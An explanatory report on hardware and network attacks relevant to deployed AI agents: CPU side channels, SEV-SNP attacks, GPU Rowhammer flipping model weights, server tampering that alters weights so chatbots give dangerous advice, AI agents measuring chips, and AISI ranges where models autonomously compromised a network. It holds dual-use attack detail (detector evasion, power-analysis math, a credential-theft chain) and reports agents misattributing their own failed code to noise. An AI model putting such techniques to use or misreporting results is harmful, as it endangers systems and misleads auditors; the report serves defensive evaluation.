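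Zen 4 made no wrong predictions in the test that had succeeded on Zen 2. Intel's processors did make wrong predictions. Trujillo and Yan did not build a complete attack on them, but told The Hacker News (2026) that they believe one is possible. Intel does not consider a fix necessary. AMD chose to fix the problem in the Linux kernel, and The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* reports that this fix has shipped.

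AI review found a similar gap in the source code of the Caliptra security module, and a model might have suspected this one from reading the Linux kernel source. But it would not have learned from the code how often an interrupt lands within six bytes, or what the predictor does afterwards on Zen 2 and Zen 4.

Defences against Spectre v2 have failed repeatedly. *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) describes an attack that leaked kernel memory from up-to-date Linux systems on six generations of Intel processors, at about 5,700 bytes per second on one of them. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the research group VUSec disclosed another variant in September 2026. This variant targets the compilers that browsers, language runtimes and the kernel use to translate code while it runs. A company that relies on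 existing protections therefore has to follow new research as well as patch its machines.

The other attack took place on a working commercial service, Cloudflare Workers, which runs small programs for Cloudflare's customers. Tens of thousands of customers can share one operating-system process. Software keeps their data apart, but a processor can speculatively read past that kind of barrier. Cloudflare knew this and had made timing hard to measure, for instance by freezing the clock while a customer's program computes.

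Schwarzl and Pedersen's team got the time over the network from a clock on another server. Such a clock is off by microseconds or even milliseconds, while a cached and an uncached read differ by a few nanoseconds. The team therefore used a pattern of reads that turns one difference in the cache into a very large number of fast or slow reads, making the total difference large enough to measure over the network. They placed a token in a program of their own, ran a second program of their own in the same process, and read the token out at up to 12 bits per second with more than 99 per cent accuracy. The best earlier attack on this service, from 2021, reached 120 bits per hour.

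Cloudflare also had a detector that watched the processor's performance counters and moved suspicious programs into separate processes. It failed for two reasons. First, it moved a program only after a run had ended, and the team kept single runs going for between five and more than 20 hours. Second, it measured wrong predictions relative to another counter, which the constant network traffic raised, so the attack looked like ordinary heavy networking. A careful code reviewer could probably have spotted the first mistake, but the second depends on how real traffic affects the counters, which cannot be seen in the code.

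The work dates from 2024 and early 2025, and Cloudflare has since changed the service. It improved the detector and now uses a hardware feature that stops programs from accessing each other's memory. Schwarzl and Pedersen say this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack in the preceding three years.

### How long a token takes to leak

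A 200-character login token has 1,600 bits, at eight bits per character. An attacker who reads 12 bits per second needs about 133 seconds to get the whole token. The same calculation gives very different times for the other attacks.

| Attack | Reported rate | Time for 1,600 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Workers, 2021 | 120 bits per hour | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Cloudflare Workers, published 2026 | Up to 12 bits per second | 133 seconds |
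| Interrupt Injection on AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes per second | 37 seconds |
| Branch Privilege Injection on one Intel design | 5.6 kibibytes per second | 0.03 seconds |

These times exclude preparation. Before Interrupt Injection can read anything useful, the attacker has to find where the kernel is in memory, which took a median of about nine minutes, and then locate the token. The times also don't account for errors. At 99 per cent accuracy, about 16 of the 1,600 bits come out wrong, and a token with one wrong bit will not open an account. An attacker could read the token five times, which takes about 11 minutes, and use the majority value for each bit. If the errors are independent, this leaves less than a 2 per cent chance that any bit is wrong.

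If the office agent's tokens expire after an hour, an attacker using the 2021 method would need 13 hours to steal one, and it would be useless by then. The newer method takes 11 minutes, which would leave most of the hour to use the token. The comparison is limited because the Cloudflare attack worked between programs in one process, while the office agent has a virtual machine to itself. An attacker in another virtual machine would need a flaw that crosses that boundary, such as VMScape, on a processor where it remains unfixed.

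The company could test for this much as Cloudflare did. It would plant a fake token in a copy of the office agent, run its own attacking program on the same processor, and see whether that program can recover the token. The fake token is the test oracle, because the tester knows what a successful attack should produce. An AI agent could run this test, but it would need a server with the same processor, firmware and settings as the rented one and no other customers on it. The company would probably have to rent a whole machine and ask the provider how the shared ones differ.

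### Attacks by the owner of the server

So far the attacker has been another customer. Some companies also want to keep out the cloud provider, and AMD sells a technology for this called SEV-SNP. It encrypts a virtual machine's memory and restricts access to it, even for the hypervisor, the provider's software that runs the virtual machines. In November 2026, researchers published two attacks on SEV-SNP, Skyfall and Mior. Both require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the firmware that starts the server, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

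Skyfall builds on the same group of AMD timing flaws that Google's customers have to patch. The hypervisor deliberately makes a protected virtual machine fail to start. By then, the processor has already loaded part of that machine's saved state into the cache, and it skips the usual clean-up. AMD's processors find cached data quickly by comparing short codes calculated from memory addresses. According to *SKYFALL*, the researchers' own summary, two different addresses can have the same code, so an attacker can pick an address that matches the protected data and sample that data through it. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine whose kernel they had changed to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, though they describe a known way to reach the same moment without changing the kernel.

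*Mior* (2026) describes what it calls a software-only attack, meaning that nobody has to open the server. The attack does not depend on timing. As the server starts, a security co-processor on the chip writes a table that records who owns each page of memory. The researchers redirected those writes to a graphics card under their control. They believe the co-processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the right ones. Start-up finished without errors, although part of the real table was still empty, and the hypervisor could then change the protections. The team tested one processor, a Zen 5 model, and read and altered a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts.

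Mior would also mislead an auditor who checked more than the code. A customer of SEV-SNP can ask the processor for an attestation report, a signed statement of which software a virtual machine started with. The team used Mior to make a malicious virtual machine produce a validly signed report that described a harmless one. An AI agent that verified the signature correctly would wrongly conclude that the machine had started with harmless software.

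According to AMD, its first fixes for both attacks date from August 2026. It planned to give server makers the firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, and customers have to get it from those makers. Mior adds no risk if the office agent runs on an ordinary virtual machine, because the provider could already read its memory. But if the company pays extra for a protected virtual machine, someone has to check whether the provider has installed the new firmware.

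### AI agents that measure chips

AI agents can already do part of this experimental work. The easiest part to automate is characterising a chip, which means finding out how its hidden components behave. For example, an auditor might want to know how many return addresses the predictor stores, or whether one program's behaviour can influence predictions for another. The answers help determine which attacks are possible, but they do not amount to an attack.

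ProcReverser, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, does this with five AI agents. One designs an experiment, one reviews it, one writes the test program, one works out why programs fail, and one interprets the measurements. All five use the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The system runs its programs on a development board containing the chip and reads the results. It has no access to the chip's design.

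The researchers wrote 26 questions about processor properties that matter for Spectre. They could score only the questions with an independently known answer, which left 16 for the C910 and 20 for gem5, a simulated processor. ProcReverser tried each question five times. On the C910, 65 of 80 attempts gave the right answer (81.3 per cent), and 15 of the 16 questions were answered correctly at least once (93.8 per cent). On gem5, 83 per cent of attempts gave the right answer, and all 20 questions were answered correctly at least once.

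The figures for single attempts are more useful, because an auditor with an unfamiliar chip might not know which of five answers was right. The C910's design is public, so the model may have read about it in training. But recall from training cannot explain the results on gem5, where the researchers hid the settings and changed some of them. When they doubled the number of stored return addresses from 8 to 16, the system measured the change correctly.

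ProcReverser failed one question in all five attempts on the C910: how many instructions does the processor run ahead before it discards them? This number helps determine whether an attack has enough time to work. On the P550, which has no full set of reference answers, ProcReverser reported a figure of about one instruction in a simple case. Given its record on the C910, a person should check that figure before anyone relies on it. The system reported that it could not answer three of the 26 questions on the P550.

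The agents did much worse when nothing forced them to complete their evidence. In one case, ProcReverser had to determine whether gem5 was prefetching, which means loading data before a program needs it. Reading memory took 6.91 processor cycles per cache line in order and 15.78 in shuffled order. Prefetching could explain this gap, but so could other things. The agents repeated the comparison with small changes, kept finding a gap, and wrongly concluded that prefetching was on. They never made a second measurement they had planned, which could have shown whether it was.

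Lyu and colleagues added a check for this. The agents must state in advance what each possible answer predicts, and an ordinary program then compares the raw measurements with those predictions. If a measurement is missing or fits several answers, the program sends the agents back to the experiment. In the prefetching case, the agents now tested whether a piece of data that no program had requested was already in the cache. In 200 trials for each reading order, they found it there three times with one order and twice with the other. A second batch gave similar numbers, and the agents correctly reported that they had detected no prefetching.

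With this check, the share of right answers on the C910 rose from 68.8 to 81.3 per cent, a gain with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 21 points. The agents also ran 44 per cent fewer test programs on average across both platforms. A single agent that did all five jobs without the check got only 17.5 per cent right. The team tested only one model, and stronger models may need less of this structure. They also tested only RISC-V processors, but the office agent's rented server almost certainly has an x86 or Arm processor.

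### Reproducing known attacks

Reproducing a published attack on a particular machine tests whether that machine is vulnerable to it. Roy Dipta and colleagues built uGen to write working demonstrations of known attacks. This is harder than copying an example, because the effects an attack relies on do not appear in its source code, and a tester has to calibrate them on the target. When the team moved from x86 to an Arm processor, for instance, the time that separates a fast read from a slow one was almost ten times smaller.

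Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest success rate on the first form of Spectre, at 100 per cent, and Qwen3-Coder had the highest on Prime+Probe, at 80 per cent. One successful demonstration cost $1.25 and took less than four minutes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

The team also removed parts of the system to see which ones it depended on. In these tests, Qwen3-Coder attempted Spectre on an Arm processor, and a run counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the secret.

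| Set-up | Successful runs out of ten |
|---|---|
| One agent with measuring tools | 0 |
| One agent with measuring tools and notes on the attack | 5 |
| Two agents with notes but no measuring tools | 1 |
| Two agents with measuring tools and notes | 7 |

The notes came from comparing the models' failed attempts with attacks that already worked, so uGen's success depends on earlier human research. No such notes would exist for an attack that nobody has published.

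When the single agent without notes ran an attack that produced no leak, it often blamed background noise or the machine's protections, although the fault lay in its own code. A company given this result would have believed that its processor was protected. A failed attack is evidence of protection only if the same attack works on a machine known to be vulnerable, so auditors should run it there first.

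### Searching for new leaks

AI systems have also found previously unreported leaks. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAgent, which looks for ways one app on Apple's iOS can work out what the user is doing in another. The spying app has no special permissions and reads only information that iOS offers to every app, such as system-wide statistics. A language model reads the documentation and suggests signals that might reveal the user's activity. SCAgent then checks that each signal matches the documentation, that an ordinary app could measure it, and that it differs between activities.

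SCAgent found 39 new ways to take such measurements, across 24 system interfaces. Using all its signals, it identified which of 100 apps was in use with 98.1 per cent accuracy, and which of 100 websites the user was visiting with 96.7 per cent. Without the signals that earlier studies had reported, its accuracy was still 95.0 per cent for apps and 90.1 per cent for websites. Apple could therefore have closed all the published leaks on those phones without stopping much of this spying.

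Most of the tests used iOS 15.3 and 16.3. On the much newer iOS 26.4.2, accuracy was 96.5 per cent for websites and 82.0 per cent for apps, though the app figure comes from a much smaller dataset. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that probe the processor's caches directly or measure power use or electromagnetic emissions, because these need different measurements and checks. SCAgent's search would not cover the leak from the office agent's table.

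Other tools search the processor itself. Such automated search predates today's language models. Osiris, a 2021 program cited by Lyu and colleagues, generates sequences of instructions and tests them for timing leaks. µRL, which Tol, Derya and Sunar presented in 2025, adds reinforcement learning. It tries instruction sequences on real Intel processors and learns from a reward it receives when one shows signs of a leak. It found leaking sequences on two Intel designs. Fuzzilicon, a fuzzer for finished x86 chips, tracks which parts of the microcode (the processor's internal instructions) each test reaches. It found previously unknown speculative-execution flaws in an older Intel design.

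These are new leaks, but people had decided in advance what kind of leak each system should look for. Trujillo and Yan instead described a new class of attack. They compared many defences against Spectre v2 and saw that the designers had all assumed nothing could disturb the predictor after it was cleaned. Much of that work is reading public material and looking for an unsound assumption, and Claude did something similar with the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. A model may well be able to find the next such class, but it would then need processors to test the idea on. Trujillo and Yan tested theirs on four processors and achieved a complete attack on one.

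## Power measurements and faults induced in memory

Constant-time code prevents a secret from affecting a program's running time, but the secret can still affect the chip's power use. A chip uses energy when its bits switch between 0 and 1, so the power it draws depends slightly on the data it processes. Someone who can measure that power may recover a secret key even from correct constant-time code.

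### Recovering a key from power traces

The usual method is correlation power analysis. Suppose an attacker has stolen a payment terminal that encrypts data with a secret key. The attacker fits a small resistor into the chip's supply line and records the voltage across it with an oscilloscope while the terminal encrypts a known input. Each recording is called a trace. The attacker can instead record the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a small coil held over it and analyze them the same way.

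After recording many traces with different inputs, the attacker guesses a small part of the key. Suppose the terminal combines each four-bit input with four bits of the key by exclusive-or, which gives a 1 wherever the two bits differ. It then looks up the result in a public table and stores the four-bit entry. The attacker can work out which entry the terminal would have stored for each input under any guess at the four key bits. Storing more ones should take more power, so the attacker uses the number of ones in each entry to predict relative power use. The attacker keeps the guess whose predictions correlate best with the measurements.

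The table shows four runs, with power in arbitrary units, and three of the 16 possible guesses. The true value is 5.

| Input | Measured power | Ones predicted by guess 5 | Ones predicted by guess 0 | Ones predicted by guess 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 14.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Correlation with power | | 0.998 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

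Guess 1 does fairly well by luck, because four runs are too few to rule it out. The method scales well to real ciphers. AES, the most common one, can use a 128-bit key, which the attacker recovers one byte at a time. Each of the 16 bytes has 256 possible values, so the attacker tests 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸.

The rest of the chip adds noise, so the right guess may have a correlation (ρ) of only 0.1. A standard estimate of the number of traces needed is:

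n = 3 + 8 × (z / ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)))²

The formula relies on Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation ρ into ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)). The transformed value has a roughly normal error with variance 1/(n − 3). A wrong guess has a true correlation near zero, so the difference between the right guess and a wrong one has variance 2/(n − 3). The formula gives the number of traces at which the expected difference equals z standard deviations. With z = 3.719, the right guess has a higher correlation than a given wrong guess 99.99 per cent of the time.

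For ρ = 0.1, the logarithm of 1.1/0.9 is 0.2007. Dividing 3.719 by this gives 18.53, whose square is about 343.5. Multiplying by 8 and adding 3 gives about 2,750 traces. If ρ is 0.01, the attacker needs about 277,000 traces. At 100 traces per second, recording takes 28 seconds in the first case and 46 minutes in the second, so a signal ten times weaker slows the attack but hardly prevents it.

### The leakage test

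Testers often want to know whether a device leaks at all before they try to extract a key. They usually run it many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs, in mixed order, and compare the average power at each moment with Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is each group's average, s² its variance and n its number of traces. The device fails if t goes above 4.5 or below −4.5. If the groups did not really differ, a value this extreme would occur at a given moment about seven times in a million. But a trace may contain 100,000 moments, so a false alarm somewhere in it is quite likely. Testers therefore commonly repeat the experiment and check whether the device fails again at the same moment.

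A pass is much weaker evidence than it seems, because it applies only to a stated number of traces and an attacker may collect more. Suppose the averages differ by 1 per cent of the noise's standard deviation. With 10,000 traces in each group, t is about 0.7 and the device passes easily, but with a million, t is about 7 and it fails.

The test can also miss a leak because it compares only averages. Many secure chips use masking, which splits a secret into random parts. Suppose a chip hides a secret bit by storing a random bit and that bit's exclusive-or with the secret. If the secret is 0, the two stored bits match, so the number of ones is 0 or 2. If the secret is 1, the stored bits differ, so the number of ones is always 1. The average is 1 in both cases, but the variance differs, and an attacker can use that difference. Testers can look for this by running a similar test on the squared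 deviations, though more complex masking requires more complex tests. A pass also doesn't rule out leaks at another coil position or with another fixed input.

A failed test does not prove that an attacker can extract the key, since some differences are unrelated to the key. An AI agent can calculate the t-statistic as well as a person can, but the result depends on which measurements somebody chose to take.

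### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

Unlike power analysis, which reveals secrets, Rowhammer changes data. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and opening one row slightly drains the rows beside it. The chip refreshes the charge at regular intervals. If a program opens the same row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip, even though the program isn't allowed to write there. One flipped bit in the office agent's spending limit could raise it from $1,000 to $1,049,576.

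*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of row openings needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, to 10,000 in its successor and 4,800 in a low-power type. The three researchers, at the University of Toronto, extended the attack to a separate graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory.

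NVIDIA does not publish how addresses map to memory rows, so the team inferred the mapping from read times. Alternating reads between two rows takes longer when both are in the same bank, a section of the memory chip. A single thread could not open rows fast enough to flip bits, but many threads together came close to the maximum of 500,000 openings per refresh period. The memory also has a defence that detects frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early, which the team bypassed by opening decoy rows as well.

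They produced only eight flips across four banks, but a single flip can ruin a model. The models stored each weight, a number learned in training, in a 16-bit format. Flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary small weight by 65,536, so 0.1 becomes about 6,550. Such flips lowered the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percentage points. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* describes the worst case, in which accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. All five models were older image classifiers, so the result does not show what one flip would do to a large language model.

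The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when a cloud provider lets customers take turns on one card. The victim's weights also had to be stored in a vulnerable memory cell, and error-correcting code (ECC) had to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the card correct a single flipped bit. It takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory, or 3 gigabytes on this card, and Particle.news' *GPUHammer Attack Prompts Nvidia to Mandate ECC on GDDR6 AI GPUs* puts the slowdown at roughly 10 per cent. NVIDIA recommended that customers turn ECC on.

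That advice now offers much less protection. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that the memory's built-in defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals. Earlier attacks had opened decoy rows as often as the rows next to the target. The Toronto team opened the adjacent rows more often than the decoys and arranged its requests so that the GPU would not merge them. This produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models with ECC off, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer.

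With so many flips, several sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. ECC can detect two flips there but not correct them, and three can make it correct the data wrongly without warning. On an A6000 with ECC on, the team caused a double flip about once an hour. Each double flip made the card unusable until someone reset it, and recovery in a cloud can take 20 minutes. With recoveries that long, an attacker who started again after every reset would keep the card out of service about a quarter of the time.

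The team also gained administrator rights with error-correcting code (ECC) turned on, by altering the page table, which records the memory each program may use. After detecting two flipped bits, the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, and an attacking program can use the corrupted data in that time.

Attacks from earlier in 2026 used bit flips in GPU memory to take control of the whole host computer. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports that two of these attacks needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access. Turning it on blocks those two attacks, but the Toronto researchers cite a third that worked with it on.

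These experiments all used GDDR6 cards. Large models often run on server GPUs that use HBM instead, and we can't tell from these results how easily an attacker could flip bits in that memory. An AI agent with access to a GPU can check the card's model, ECC setting and count of corrected errors in seconds. Testing how readily the card's bits flip is riskier, because the test can crash the card for everyone using it. The card also permanently retires memory rows after uncorrectable errors, and after nine such errors in one bank it may qualify as defective.

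### Model weights altered through the server

In October 2026, CNN reported that attackers can tamper with AI hardware to make chatbots give dangerous answers (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). The story was based on *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report that the security firm Eclypsium produced with NVIDIA. The attack changed the model's weights through other parts of the server rather than through Rowhammer or any other memory fault.

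Kalaycı (2026) explains in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* that the attacker must first access either the data processing unit, which handles traffic for the server, or the baseboard management controller, a small computer through which administrators control the server remotely. Certain protections must also be off. An attacker who controls the data processing unit can then read and change the server's memory.

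In one demonstration, the researchers altered a model so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Eclypsium sells hardware security, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, but two independent experts consulted by CNN found the work credible.

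Many companies check that a model file is genuine before they load it. An attacker can change the weights in memory after this check, according to Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The damage could be hard to spot. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) gives the report's example of a coding model that starts to weaken the checks on security certificates. A company could regularly ask its model a fixed set of questions and compare the answers, but this would probably miss a change that affected only one topic.

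Counterfeit or altered chips create a similar problem before anyone installs the server. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that counterfeits are entering global distribution channels. A counterfeit may be a used or cheaper chip with a false label, and it may lack protections an auditor assumes it has. A deliberately altered chip could contain an extra circuit that stays inactive until it receives a particular input. Buyers can check the chip's supply records, X-ray it and compare its behaviour with a genuine part's. A model could help compare the X-ray images, but a dormant circuit might still pass all of these checks.

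### Poschmann's argument about side channels

Language models have greatly changed the search for bugs in code, but Poschmann argues in *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* that they will change side-channel work much less. In his view, models are good at software review because they can connect information across huge codebases. Cryptographic code is comparatively small and mathematically well defined, so there is less to connect. The hard part of side-channel work is extracting a faint signal from careful measurements, and specialists already have statistical methods for that. He expects AI to automate some experiments and help interpret data, but calls its advantage "more incremental than transformational".

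Poschmann is a vice president at PQShield, which sells cryptographic security for hardware and software, so his company benefits if customers believe they need specialists. He also gives no experimental results. He is right to distinguish understanding code from measuring a chip, but that doesn't mean models will add little to the measuring.

The best available evidence comes from AI agents that test processor timing, and it is mixed. ProcReverser's agents measured chips well, but a single agent without the system's checks mostly failed. This supports Poschmann's view that statistical discipline matters more than broad knowledge. SCAgent's results are evidence against that view, because its language model found new leaks partly by reading documentation, a strength he considers less relevant here. Neither system measured power or electromagnetic emissions.

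Analysing power traces is probably easier to automate than he implies. Correlation power analysis needs only a short program, which a current model can write and correct. For about a decade, researchers have also trained neural networks on traces from a device they control, then used them to recover keys from a similar device. These networks can cope with traces that don't line up in time, which people used to have to prepare carefully by hand. An agent can train and run these networks, although they are not language models.

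An agent can also do part of the measuring. Many oscilloscopes accept commands from a computer, and a motorised table can move a coil across a chip. The agent could send an input, record a trace, calculate the correlation, and try another position if the signal is weak. But a person must still get the device, open it without breaking it, connect the probe, and notice if a loose wire is causing the noise. A better model therefore makes laboratory time more productive, but only for people who have access to a laboratory. It also helps attackers who have the equipment but lack the statistical skill, so even a small advantage could increase the number of people able to carry out these attacks.

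### Data centres and devices in an attacker's hands

The importance of each threat depends mostly on who can touch the hardware and who can run programs on it.

| Threat | Agent in a data centre | Agent in a robot, phone or payment device |
|---|---|---|
| Power or electromagnetic measurement | Usually minor, unless the company distrusts the provider's staff | Serious, because an attacker can buy or steal a device and measure it for weeks |
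| Rowhammer | Serious where customers share a GPU or memory | Possible on phones, which run apps from many developers, but unlikely on a device that runs only its maker's software |
| Tampering through server management hardware | Serious, because one controller can give access to a model with many users | Usually absent, though someone holding the device may be able to replace its firmware |
| Counterfeit or altered chips | The provider has to check its suppliers | The device's maker has to check its suppliers |

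Attackers can sometimes use power analysis against a server without physical access to it. Some processors report their own energy use to software, and in 2020 researchers recovered cryptographic keys from Intel's readings this way. Intel and operating system developers then restricted access to the readings. For the office agent, the company can check that ordinary programs on its virtual machine cannot read them, and ask the provider whether other customers can.

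A person holding a device can also cause faults directly, for example by briefly cutting its voltage so that the chip skips a security check. Makers of payment devices therefore commonly send them to certification laboratories for physical attack tests. A company that put its agent in delivery robots would need similar tests and a separate key for each robot. If all the robots shared one key, an attacker could steal one robot, extract the key, and use it against the whole fleet. An AI reviewer could spot a shared key in the code or the manufacturing records without measuring anything.

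## Network exploits and the running system

An attacker can steal the office agent's login tokens through a mistake in the surrounding network, even if the agent's code is sound and its processor is well protected. Administrators constantly open connections, add accounts and install updates, and few of these changes appear in a repository. The strongest AI models are now very good at finding such mistakes, but only if they are allowed to test the running system.

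### What exists only in the running network

Many companies generate their cloud networks from files, and a model can review those files like any other code. But the files record what somebody intended. The network may differ because an administrator changed a setting by hand, an update failed, or a machine is older than the files. An attacker has to deal with the network as it is:

- Routes determine which machines can reach each other. A port, or numbered entry point, that an administrator opened for an afternoon's repair may still be open a year later.
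- Name lookup converts a machine's name into a numeric address. If the company stops renting an address but keeps the old record, the next customer to rent that address may receive the company's traffic.
- Accounts often stay active after the people who used them have left.
- People reuse passwords, so a password stolen from an unimportant machine may also open an important one.
- Some machines accept requests from certain others without asking for a password. Administrators call this trust, and whoever controls the trusted machine inherits it.
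- The installed version of a program may be older than the version in the repository. The EDK II network-boot flaw, for example, stays on a server until somebody installs new firmware.

Attackers often exploit ordinary weaknesses like these. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, and that none of these attacks exploited new weaknesses. The attackers used cheap models and attack software originally written for red teams.

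AI agents add to the problem because each one needs its own accounts. Three-quarters of organisations say they do not fully oversee what their AI agents' and tools' accounts do (Geller, 2026, *Companies are failing to keep up with AI’s sprawl*). The office agent's accounts could easily go unwatched.

### A chain of three acceptable settings

Suppose the office agent gets its login tokens from a token store, a small service inside the company's network. When engineers set up the store, only the agent's machine was on that part of the network, so they did not require a password. A year later, administrators connected a monitoring machine to the same part of the network to alert them if the agent stopped working. The contractor who set up the monitoring has since left, but their account still works. It can only view charts and run small checks on the monitoring machine.

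An attacker who obtains the contractor's old password can log in to the monitoring machine and retrieve the tokens from the token store. Every program works as its developers intended, and somebody had a good reason for each setting.

| Setting | Why somebody accepted it | Where the company can see it | Would the repository reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token store answers without a password | Only the agent could reach it | The code that requests a token | Yes |
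| The monitoring machine can reach the token store | Staff need to know when the agent fails | The cloud provider's control panel | Only if the company generates its network from files |
| The contractor's account still works | It can only view charts and run checks | The company's list of accounts | No |

A careful code reviewer would notice the missing password but might well rate it as a minor problem, because nothing in the code suggests that another machine can reach the store. The danger comes from the combination of the missing password and a network that lets other machines connect. A network with 100 settings has 4,950 possible combinations of two settings and 161,700 of three.

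Attackers start from whatever they already control, look for what it can reach, and repeat the search from there, rather than trying every possible path. An auditor can do the same with a list of the company's routes and accounts. Formal proofs can cover every path the list allows, but the list may be incomplete or out of date. A more direct test is to put a fake token in a credential store, log in to a monitoring machine with a contractor's account, and try to fetch the token.

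Removing any one of the three settings breaks the chain. Closing the contractor's account takes a minute, but the next forgotten account would reopen the path. If the token store required a password from every caller, a stray account on another machine would no longer be enough for the attack.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI uses cyber ranges to measure whether models can find and complete such chains by themselves. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in three. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain the difference between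 three and six. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in three of ten attempts.

AISI deliberately built a weak path into its earlier ranges for the models to find, but not into Zero Energy. It spent five months designing, building and securing this range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the architecture. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate groups of Windows machines and accounts, for the main business, administration and research. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and security software watches for malicious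 programs.

Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no account on the company's Windows systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research group by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI told the models only this goal.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
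| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Constantin reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Lin and colleagues give a rate of $60 an hour for professional testers, so $168 would pay for less than three hours of a person's work.

Twelve successes in 12 runs support, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate above about 78 per cent, so the model may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹², which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.78. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the figure is about 76 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the figure to about 66 per cent.

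These percentages apply only to Zero Energy. All 23 successful runs attacked the same network, so a single mistake by its designers could have helped every one of them. A company can't conclude that the model would succeed on 78 per cent of real networks.

How the models worked is more informative about other networks. Zorz reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. Constantin quotes Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, as saying the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer."

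AISI also said that the result supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is much better evidence of the second ability than of the first, because its network was simulated.

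### What the simulated network left out

Several features of the range made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run network. Nobody responded to the security software's alarms because the range had no security team, human or AI. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that isolate sensitive data such as passwords, because they did not work well in the simulation. When GPT-6.2 Astra attacked the machines in November, they also lacked security updates from September onwards.

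The models also had an unplanned advantage. AISI had meant them to break into machines on the outer edge of the network before attacking anything inside, but a mistake in a router's settings let them skip this stage and reach protected internal services directly. The mistake is a good example of a weakness in a running network, since the router did not work as intended even though experts had helped build the range and review its architecture.

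Other features probably made the attack harder. The network was small and new, without the old machines and half-forgotten accounts that build up in a real company and usually help an attacker. It had no real users for a model to deceive. AISI adds that larger budgets, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve the results. Most companies now manage their accounts through a cloud provider. Zero Energy did not simulate this, so the test is weak evidence either way about that part of a network.

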